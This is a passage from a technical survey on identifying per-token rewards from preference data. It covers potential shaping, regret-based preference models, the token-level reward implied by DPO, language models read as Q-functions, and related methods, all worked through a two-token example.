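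For one particular reward, many other changes also leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, lowering the score of AB from 0 to −5 would keep AA the best response but make judges choose AA over AB far more often. We can therefore learn less about the reward from an optimal policy than from a full set of noisy comparisons.

Later researchers extended shaping to potentials that depend on the time step or the action as well as the state. For text, these potentials are already functions of a prefix, because the prefix's length gives the time step, and a prefix plus the chosen token is the next prefix.

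Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to transitions that the agent can never reach. Their general theorem again assumes infinite trajectories and a discount factor below 1. The potential must have the same value at every starting state, because their judges can compare trajectories with different starts. Developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so the potential's starting value can differ between prompts.

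In a general environment, many paths may lead to the same state, so their proof must work forward from the state rather than back. They compare the remaining return from the state under each reward and show that the difference is the same for every continuation. For text, this difference equals the $\Phi$ constructed above from the unique path to the state. They use a discount factor to keep returns finite over infinite trajectories, but every text response ends, so the argument also works with a factor of 1.

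Inverse reinforcement learning runs into the same ambiguity when it starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda$. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

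$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Counting explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves one number per state free. For text, comparisons of whole responses also leave one number per state free.

Cao and colleagues' main results assume an infinite horizon, but they show that the ambiguity persists over a finite horizon when the reward can vary with time. If the reward must stay the same at every time step, it can become identifiable up to a constant, because the agent faces the same state at different distances from the end. This requires that the agent can return to its starting state, since otherwise adding a constant to every reward in that state doesn't change its behaviour. A model that only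 appends tokens never returns to its prompt or to any other prefix.

These papers also assume different kinds of reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that early work assumed state rewards and Cao and colleagues assumed state-action rewards. Their own analysis also lets the reward depend on the next state, which they find reveals structure that the narrower forms miss. When states are prefixes, the three forms coincide, so the results can be compared directly.

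### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

The identification theorem assumes that judges choose with Bradley-Terry noise. Judges who never made mistakes would reveal only how responses rank, not how far apart their scores are. In the two-token example, they would always prefer AA to BA and BA to AB, and would call BA and BB equal. They would make the same choices if AA scored 100 instead of 2. Noisy judges prefer AA to AB 88 percent of the time, which implies a score difference of 2.

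Skalse and colleagues leave open what noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories determine about the reward in general environments. They prove only that such comparisons can't detect shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, or changes to unreachable transitions. For text, two per-token rewards fit the same noiseless comparisons exactly when they rank the responses by total reward in the same order. The condition is this simple because the reward at the last token can be set to give each response any total.

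Preferences between lotteries over responses reveal an intermediate amount about the responses' total rewards. If a judge is indifferent between BA for certain and a coin toss between AA and AB, then BA's total reward is halfway between those of AA and AB. Enough such choices determine the totals up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

The table applies these results to the two-token example. The last column counts how many of the six token rewards' degrees of freedom remain.

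| Data about complete responses | What remains undetermined | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Division among tokens | 2 |
| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise | Division and a constant | 3 |
| Preferences between lotteries | Division, a constant and a scale | 4 |
| Noiseless comparisons | Division and all of the totals except their order | 5, within limits set by the order |

The order of the totals is enough to find the best response, but training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy also requires the size of the differences between totals, because the algorithm trades gains in score against the penalty.

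Noise in the judges' choices reveals the size of a reward difference only if the noise has the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data. The assumption is doubtful when judges disagree because they have different tastes. The Bradley-Terry model infers the same difference whether 88 percent of people prefer one answer slightly or strongly. Better data could correct the resulting errors in the total rewards, but even exact totals would not determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

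### Summed reward and regret

Judges could instead compare *fragments*, meaning stretches of text that run from one prefix to a later one. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible transition. The log odds of preferring a one-token fragment to an empty one would be that token's reward. Comparing fragments would therefore show whether the reward had been shaped and how it was divided among tokens.

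The proof assumes that people judge a fragment by the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people rarely do. They illustrate this with an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One fragment takes two steps toward the goal, and another takes two steps away. The rewards in each sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each fragment equally often, but most people would prefer the first.

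Their alternative is based on *regret*, which measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward still obtainable from state $s$. When transitions are deterministic, the regret of a fragment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_{t\in\sigma} r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big].$$

When transitions are random, the regret calculation has to correct for luck. To get the probability that a person prefers one fragment to another, the regret model subtracts the first fragment's regret from the second's and applies the logistic function. In the goal example, the agent that walks away has a regret of 4, two points for the wasted steps and two for the steps needed to undo them. The fragment that approaches the goal has a regret of 0, so the model predicts that people choose it about 98 percent of the time.

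For complete responses to one prompt, the two models agree. Both responses start at $x$, and no reward remains after either of them ends, so each has regret $V^*(x) - G_r(y)$. The difference in regret is

$$\text{regret}(y_2) - \text{regret}(y_1) = G_r(y_1) - G_r(y_2),$$

which is the difference in summed reward. No data on finished responses to a single prompt can therefore show which model describes the judges.

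They can disagree when judges see unfinished text. Suppose judges compare the one-token fragments A and B in the two-token example. The table shows how often the judges would prefer A.

| Per-token reward | Reward of A | Reward of B | Summed-reward model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| Worst-case reward | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Best-case reward | 2 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

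The regret column is constant because shaping doesn't change regret. Shaping adds $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$ to the summed reward, but it also lowers $V^*$ by $\Phi$ at both ends, and the changes cancel. If judges follow the regret model, comparing fragments won't determine how reward is divided among tokens any more than comparing whole responses does. The comparisons would show that A is the better start if the rest is written optimally, but not how much reward A itself earns.

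The evidence for the regret model is suggestive. Knox and colleagues report that in their 2022 study, it fit a set of human preferences better than the summed-reward model did and needed fewer labels to learn from. But the same researchers proposed the regret model, and they acknowledge that it doesn't always describe human preferences.

The difference already matters for chatbots, because a conversation can continue after each reply. Developers usually learn a reward from comparisons of single replies and then maximize it one reply at a time, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that the summed-reward model gives no justification for ignoring later turns. Under the regret model, the learned function already measures how good each reply is for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

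Comparisons of fragments can also fail to show preferences about length. Knox and colleagues assume that the two fragments in a pair have equal lengths, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison. But if an agent can choose when to stop, the constant can affect that choice. On text, a positive constant would favour long responses. Comparing complete responses of different lengths identifies the constant, because it changes the total reward of a 200-token response twice as much as that of a 100-token response. In the two-token example, every response has the same length, so the constant is another form of shaping.

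To fix the same problem in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues added fragments that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is zero. When they treated the learned function as a reward, the resulting policies performed much better.

### Data that would fix the division

Demonstrations are the easiest data to add to comparisons, because developers often collect them first. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward if each rules out reward functions that the other can't. Demonstrations from an entropy-regularized expert don't help here. For a single prompt, the expert's policy and the noisy comparisons both determine the reward up to potential shaping, so combining them doesn't narrow it further.

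Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward but have sufficiently different discount factors or transition rules, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. To apply this to text, a developer would need judgments of the same responses under, say, discount factors of 1 and ½. In the two-token example, these would give $r_1+r_2$ and $r_1+\tfrac12 r_2$ for every response, each up to a constant. Solving for the two token rewards would leave only one unknown constant per position. But it is hard to see how a developer could get people to discount later tokens by a set factor when they judge a response.

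Comparing alternative next tokens after a shared prefix is more practical. If judges follow the summed-reward model, these comparisons reveal the differences between the tokens' rewards. Together with the response totals, they force $\Phi$ to be equal at prefixes that share a parent. If one of the alternatives is the end-of-sequence token, that value must be zero. If the model can stop at any point, only the prompt's constant remains free. The worst-case and best-case rewards would then be easy to tell apart, because they rank A and B differently.

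Economists have long worked on the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model of sequential choice, in which people receive private random shocks to their preferences, is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. A common solution in economics is to fix the reward of one *anchor action* in every state, and this would also work for text. If the anchor token's reward is known at every unfinished prefix, then shaping can't change it, so adding the anchor token must leave $\Phi$ unchanged. Since $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the response, and anchor tokens can be followed there from any prefix, $\Phi$ is zero everywhere.

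However, the choice of anchor can determine which token looks worse. In the two-token example, if we assume that B earns zero at every prefix, A earns −1 as a first token and looks worse than B, but if we assume this of A instead, B earns −1 as a first token and looks worse. An anchor is evidence about how reward is divided among tokens only if we have an independent reason to believe that its assumed reward is correct.

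One natural way to settle per-token rewards is to assume that the end-of-sequence token always earns zero. Any other token's reward is then the score of the response ending just after that token, minus the score of the response ending just before it. Both count as complete responses, so comparisons of whole responses could identify the difference. But this method judges each token by how well the response would read if it ended there, so the opening words of a proof by contradiction would earn little, even if the proof depended on them.

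Direct preference optimization assigns each token a definite reward without this extra data, because its formula sets the potential to the soft value of each prefix under the reference policy.

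## The per-token reward implied by direct preference optimization

The standard pipeline first fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains a policy to maximize that model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) combined the two stages into a single loss on the policy's probabilities. Its derivation treats the whole response as one action. A second derivation, published a year later, treats each token as an action and reaches the same loss, but it also explains what each token's log-probability ratio means.

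### The loss for whole responses

Take one prompt $x$ with a score $r(x,y)$ for each response, and assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

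$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Substituting this into the penalized objective shows that, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

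Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But a Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

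This is the loss for training a reward model, with a log ratio in place of the learned score. We call $\beta$ times that log ratio the *implied total* of the response, written $\hat r(x,y)$. Training needs only stored pairs, with no sampling from the policy. In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a human-written one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best sampling temperature.

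Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, which is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Every token in both responses gets the same weight. If the two responses begin with the same tokens, the log probabilities of those tokens cancel and contribute nothing to the gradient.

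Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show that requiring the score to be a log ratio doesn't limit which preferences DPO can fit. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal policy, and subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ turns any set of scores into log ratios. In the two-token example, $Z(x)$ is 3.456, so DPO subtracts its logarithm, 1.240, from each of the four scores.

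### The same loss token by token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from a per-token reward $r(s,a)$. The derivation works backward from the finished responses, where the soft value $V$ is zero. If the next token must end the response, choosing it is the one-step problem solved above, with tokens instead of responses. One position earlier, the choice is again a one-step problem, but the payoff for a token is its own reward plus the best penalized return obtainable afterwards. Repeating this back to the prompt gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

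$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+V(T(s,a))}{\beta}\Big).$$

An ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest value of $r(s,a)+V(T(s,a))$ over the possible tokens. The soft version approaches this maximum as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. The optimal policy at each prefix is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+V(T(s,a))-V(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

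Taking logarithms gives the identity that connects DPO with potential shaping:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(T(s,a))-V(s).$$

The left side is the *implied token reward* of the optimal policy. The right side is the original reward after potential shaping, with the soft value as the potential.

Substituting the soft Bellman equation into itself until every response is finished gives

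$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\text{remaining reward})/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big].$$

So $V(s)$ is an average, taken on an exponential scale, over the ways the reference policy might finish the text. It is also the highest penalized return any policy can obtain from $s$. At the prompt, it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Along a complete response, the intermediate soft values cancel:

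$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=G_r(y)-V(x).$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V(x)$ drops out of the comparison just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. This leaves the DPO loss with each log ratio written as a sum over tokens. The sum equals the whole-response log ratio for any model, so the token-level derivation requires no change to the training code.

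### The two-token example solved

Take the reward that gives the whole score at the second token, with $\beta=1$ and the uniform reference policy. The soft values are

$$V(A)=\log\big(\tfrac12e^{2}+\tfrac12e^{0}\big)=1.434,\qquad V(B)=\log\big(\tfrac12e^{1}+\tfrac12e^{1}\big)=1,$$

$$V(\text{start})=\log\big(\tfrac12e^{1.434}+\tfrac12e^{1}\big)=1.240.$$

The identity then gives all six implied token rewards. Multiplying the reference probability of ½ by the exponential of a token's reward gives that token's probability under the optimal policy.

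| Prefix entered | Original reward | Change in soft value | Implied reward | Optimal probability of the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.434 − 1.240 | 0.194 | 0.607 |
| B | 0 | 1 − 1.240 | −0.240 | 0.393 |
| AA | 2 | 0 − 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| AB | 0 | 0 − 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| BA | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BB | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The implied totals are 0.760 for AA, −1.240 for AB and −0.240 for both BA and BB. Each is 1.240 below the response's score, so the preference probabilities for every pair of responses are unchanged. The policy generates AA 53.4 percent of the time, AB 7.2 percent, and BA and BB 19.7 percent each. AA is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as AB, which matches the whole-response formula.

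The policy's average score is 1.462 and its penalty is 0.222, which leaves 1.240, the soft value of the prompt. The policy that chooses A with probability 0.8 at both steps has a higher average score, 1.48, but its penalty is 0.385, which leaves 1.095.

The second token of BA earns 1 under the original reward, but its implied reward is 0 because a score of 1 is already certain once the model has written B. The first A earns 0 under the original reward, but its implied reward is positive because writing A first makes a score of 2 possible.

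### One reward from each equivalence class

The derivation gives the same result whichever version of the reward it starts from. In the version that gives one point early, the soft value of A falls to 0.434 and that of B to 0, while the prompt's stays at 1.240. The implied reward of the first A is then 1 + 0.434 − 1.240 = 0.194, as before. In general, shaping a reward with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the soft value by $\Phi$ at every prefix, and the changes in reward and soft value cancel in the identity.

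DPO therefore picks one reward from each class of rewards that differ only by shaping. The choice follows from the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to 1 at every unfinished prefix:

$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}=1,$$

where $\hat r(s,a)$ is the implied token reward. Comparisons of whole responses leave one free number per unfinished prefix, and this condition provides one equation per unfinished prefix. Only one member of the class can satisfy them all. For any member that does, the soft Bellman equation gives a soft value of zero at every prefix, so that member is already its own implied reward.

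These equations contain only the reference policy and $\beta$, which the developer chose, and no information from the labelers. A different reference policy would therefore give different token rewards for the same preferences. If a labeler valued tokens by the worst-case reward, which gives 0 to a first A and 1 to a first B, DPO with unlimited comparisons would still assign 0.194 to A and −0.240 to B. It would fit every judgment of finished responses but rank the two opening tokens in the opposite order from the labeler.

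Rafailov and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. Fix a reference policy and some $\beta>0$, and let the value of every terminal state be zero. Then every class of rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, or with its extension to rankings (the Plackett-Luce model), contains a reward of the form

$$\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s).$$

The comparisons must start from the same prompt and run to the end of the response. DPO can represent any dense reward only up to shaping, although the theorem has been summarized without that qualification. For example, no policy has the worst-case reward itself as its implied reward, because the sum above would be ½e⁰ + ½e¹ ≈ 1.86 at the prompt, and it must be 1.

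The theorem also shows only what a policy can represent, and training on a limited set of pairs may not produce it. If every pair compared AA with AB, the loss would determine the probabilities of the second token after A. The first token's contribution would cancel in every pair, so its implied reward would depend on how the network happened to generalize.

The selected reward is an *advantage function*, which measures how much an action improves or worsens the agent's prospects. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the soft value approaches the best obtainable return, and the implied reward of a token approaches the negative of its regret. Knox and colleagues think people's comparisons reflect this quantity. In the example, the limiting values are 0 for a first A, −1 for a first B and −2 for a B after A.

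The condition that the probabilities add up to 1 also helps explain why the probability of preferred responses often *falls* during DPO training. For a policy that differs from the reference at prefix $s$, the average implied reward over the reference policy's own choices is negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

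After the prefix A in the example, this average is (0.566 − 1.434)/2 = −0.434. At the start of training, the two policies are the same and every implied reward is zero, so the average can only go down. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble its output. When Rafailov and colleagues did this with Reddit summaries, the total implied rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the totals showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero. The formula constrains only an average, so an individual preferred response can still become more probable.

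### In what sense a language model is a Q-function

For the Q-function, the expected return after each action, Rafailov and colleagues assume optimal choices from then on and include the reference policy's log probability:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(T(s,a)).$$

With this definition, the soft Bellman equation and the optimal policy become

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

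A language model has the same structure. At each prefix it outputs a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If $\ell(s,a)$ is the logit, then setting $Q(s,a)=\beta\,\ell(s,a)$ makes the model's probabilities equal to the optimal policy for that Q-function. (Rafailov and colleagues divide the logits by $\beta$ before applying the softmax, so in their notation $Q$ is the logit itself.)

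Their Lemma 1 shows that some reward lies behind any such Q-function. For a fixed reference policy and $\beta$, each per-token reward has exactly one optimal Q-function, and each Q-function is optimal for exactly one per-token reward. The lemma assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the process never returns to an earlier prefix, and that values are zero at the end. To get from the reward to $Q$, work backward from the finished responses. To get from $Q$ to the reward, rearrange the definition:

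$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)-V(T(s,a)).$$

Two different rewards can't have the same Q-function. If two rewards differ, there is some prefix and next token where they differ but after which they agree on every continuation. The soft value of the resulting prefix is then the same under both rewards. Since the Q-function is the reward plus this soft value, the two Q-functions differ at that prefix and token.

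Any language model is therefore the optimal Q-function for *some* reward, even if its weights are random. This is a weak claim about the model, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Preference training connects the reward to what people want.

Lemma 1 is consistent with the identification theorem, which leaves one number per unfinished prefix undetermined, because the lemma pairs rewards with Q-functions, and many Q-functions give the same policy. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to all the logits at prefix $s$ does not change the probabilities, but it raises both $Q(s,\cdot)$ and $V(s)$ by $\beta c(s)$. The reward obtained from Lemma 1 then rises by $\beta c(s)$ for every token that can follow $s$ and falls by the same amount for the token that led to $s$. This is potential shaping with $\Phi(s)=-\beta c(s)$.

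In the example, logits of 1.307 and −0.693 after the prefix A give the optimal probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Adding 100 to both logits leaves these probabilities unchanged. Under Lemma 1, however, it would lower the reward for the first A by 100 and raise the reward for whichever token follows it by 100.

The DPO loss depends only on log probabilities, so it doesn't train this constant. The difference between two logits at one prefix is therefore meaningful, but comparing raw logits at different prefixes doesn't show which text has better prospects. Using $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the Q-function removes the constant. The soft value is then zero at every prefix, and the reward from Lemma 1 is the implied token reward. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) instead describes a method that uses the constant to build an additional scoring function and trains it to make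 generated sequences more coherent.

The Q-function view also has a consequence for search. Some systems generate several partial responses and use a separate value model to decide which to continue. Suppose a search algorithm ranks partial responses by the rewards so far, plus $\beta$ times their log probability under the reference policy, plus the soft value of the last prefix. By the identity, that sum equals

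$$V(x)+\sum_t\beta\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t),$$

so ranking them by probability under the optimal policy gives the same order without a value model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 held-out Reddit prompts, keeping five instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimization of an imperfect learned reward.

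### Adding up implied rewards to a prefix

A sum of implied rewards over part of a response also has an exact interpretation. Let $q(s)$ be the sum of $\hat r$ over the tokens from the start of the response to prefix $s$. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that

$$q(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

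where the reference policy completes the response from $s$. They use this sum to score the steps of mathematical solutions when only the final answers have labels.

Their proof is by induction from the last token, but splitting the response in two gives a shorter one. Let $z$ be the part of the response after $s$. The exponential of the implied total is just a ratio of probabilities, so

$$e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=e^{q(s)/\beta}\,\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}.$$

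The first factor is the same for every continuation. The average of the second factor under the reference policy is

$$\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}=\sum_z\pi(z\mid s)=1,$$

which leaves $e^{q(s)/\beta}$.

In the example, the two possible responses with prefix A have implied totals of 0.760 and −1.240. The formula gives $\log(\tfrac12e^{0.760}+\tfrac12e^{-1.240})=0.194$, which is the implied reward of the first A. For any optimal policy, $q(s)$ is the original reward collected up to $s$, plus $V(s)$, minus $V(x)$.

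The proof requires only that both models generate one token at a time from the same vocabulary, that their responses end, and that the reference policy gives positive probability to everything the other model can write. The identity therefore holds for any training loss, even for two untrained models. But it relates $q(s)$ only to the model's own implied totals. If those totals poorly predict which solutions are correct, the prefix sums will too.

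$q(s)$ is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation of the final reward. They prove these bounds and show that $q(s)$ approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. For the prefix A, the average implied total is −0.240 and the maximum is 0.760. The table shows the effect of changing $\beta$ in the example, with the four scores fixed and the optimal policy recalculated for each $\beta$.

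| $\beta$ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Implied reward of first A minus first B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.931 | 1 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 1.434 | 1 | 0.434 |
| 10 | 1.050 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Approaching infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As before, the credit for the first A depends on which policy chooses the second token, and in DPO that policy depends on $\beta$. With a large $\beta$, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy, which scores 1 on average after either opening. With a small $\beta$, only the best continuation matters after each opening. Changing $\beta$ after training doesn't have this effect, because it multiplies all the implied rewards by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

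Yuan and colleagues compare $q(s)$ with two common ways of labeling a step by sampling continuations from it. The first gives the step the maximum score if any continuation reaches the right answer, which overestimates the step's value. The second uses the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, which they argue is often too low because a weak model rarely solves hard problems. They suggest that a value between the two could be more accurate.

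The fraction of correct samples is the right target if the label should measure the probability that the reference policy will finish correctly, and more samples would reduce its error. The soft value lies between that probability and the maximum score, and it can be close to the maximum. The experiments used $\beta=0.05$. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a prefix from which the reference policy succeeds half the time would have a soft value of 0.965, and one from which it succeeds 1 percent of the time would still have 0.770.

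They also train models on single responses labeled right or wrong, treating $\sigma(\hat r(x,y))$ as the probability that the response is correct. The prefix-sum identity still holds, but DPO's guarantee that log ratios can fit any set of scores doesn't. That guarantee relies on comparisons staying the same when a constant is added to every response's score, and adding a constant does change each response's probability of being correct. Since $q$ is zero at the prompt, $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ must average 1 over the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 95 percent of the time and $\beta=0.05$, the implied totals of correct responses can average at most 0.003. The model would then have to give a typical correct answer a probability of being correct barely above 50 percent.

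### Rewards read from ordinary language models

Since every language model is a Q-function for some reward, a model with no preference training has one too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, propose using it to judge responses. They show that training a model to predict the next token of human text also solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with the logits as the Q-function. The resulting *endogenous reward* is

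$$r_{\text{end}}(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(T(s,a)),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of a bonus for randomness, and $V$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the summed exponentials of $Q/\alpha$. There is no reference policy in the formula. Over a whole response, the soft values cancel, leaving $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$. The reward thus ranks responses to a prompt by how probable the model finds them.

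Li and colleagues point out that responses common in the training data will score highly, which seems to reward typical text more than good text. The prompt can change which responses are probable. Some methods show a model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues treat these methods as special cases of the endogenous reward.

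How the endogenous reward is divided among tokens depends on the free constant in the logits. Next-token training doesn't determine that constant, so two models with identical probabilities can assign different endogenous rewards to the same token. The difference between the total rewards of any two responses to a prompt is still the same for both models.

Li and colleagues accept that even complete knowledge of the human writers' policy wouldn't reveal the true reward, and instead bound the error in predicted preferences. They assume that the writers' policy is optimal for the true reward plus the randomness bonus. For responses of $H$ tokens, the predicted and true preference probabilities then differ by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in the log probability of any token at any prefix. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with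 $\alpha=1$ and 200 tokens, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01. A model is unlikely to be that accurate about every rare token, so the bound gives little assurance about real models.

A model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward when the randomness bonus has the same weight $\alpha$, so exact optimization on that reward would leave the model unchanged. Any change has to come from reducing or removing the bonus, which favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

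Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive the same mapping without starting from reinforcement learning. An *energy-based model* scores each complete response and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The optimal policy in the whole-response derivation has this form, with $r(x,y)/\beta+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as the score. A language model instead multiplies next-token probabilities. The chain rule of probability converts either description into the other, and Blondel and colleagues show that for these models the conversion is the soft Bellman equation.

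Computing per-token rewards from a model's logits takes time proportional to the length of the response, and all positions can be processed in parallel. Computing the logits of the optimal policy for a given reward takes far more computation, because it requires a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Developers therefore have to approximate that policy by training a model.

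The mapping also shows how a model that chooses one token at a time can account for later text. The logit for a token includes the soft value of the prefix it leads to. In the two-token example, the optimal policy starts with A 60.7 percent of the time, even when the reward is zero until the second token. Blondel and colleagues prove the exact correspondence for functions that can take any value at each prefix. A real network uses the same weights at every prefix, so how well it accounts for later text depends on how accurately training approximates the soft values.

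## Preference models that compare tokens or prefixes instead of responses

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry model to complete responses, and the reference policy determines how the reward is divided among tokens. Because a language model generates one token at a time, several researchers have tried applying the preference model to tokens or prefixes instead. These methods still train on labels for whole responses, so each must assume how a preference between two responses relates to their tokens or prefixes.

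For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$, let the *margin* at position $i$ be the difference in implied token reward:

$$m_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid s_i^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid s_i^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid s_i^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid s_i^l)}.$$

A response that has already ended contributes zero. In this notation, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\sum_i m_i)$.

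### TDPO: a divergence term at each token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that DPO moved the policy away from its reference faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, keeps the comparison of whole responses but adds a term that measures this drift at every token.

Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the expected return if the model writes token $a$ and the reference policy writes the rest. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be its average over the reference policy's own choices, and let $A_{\text{ref}}=Q_{\text{ref}}-V_{\text{ref}}$. At each prefix, TDPO's target policy maximizes the expected $A_{\text{ref}}$ minus the usual penalty, which gives

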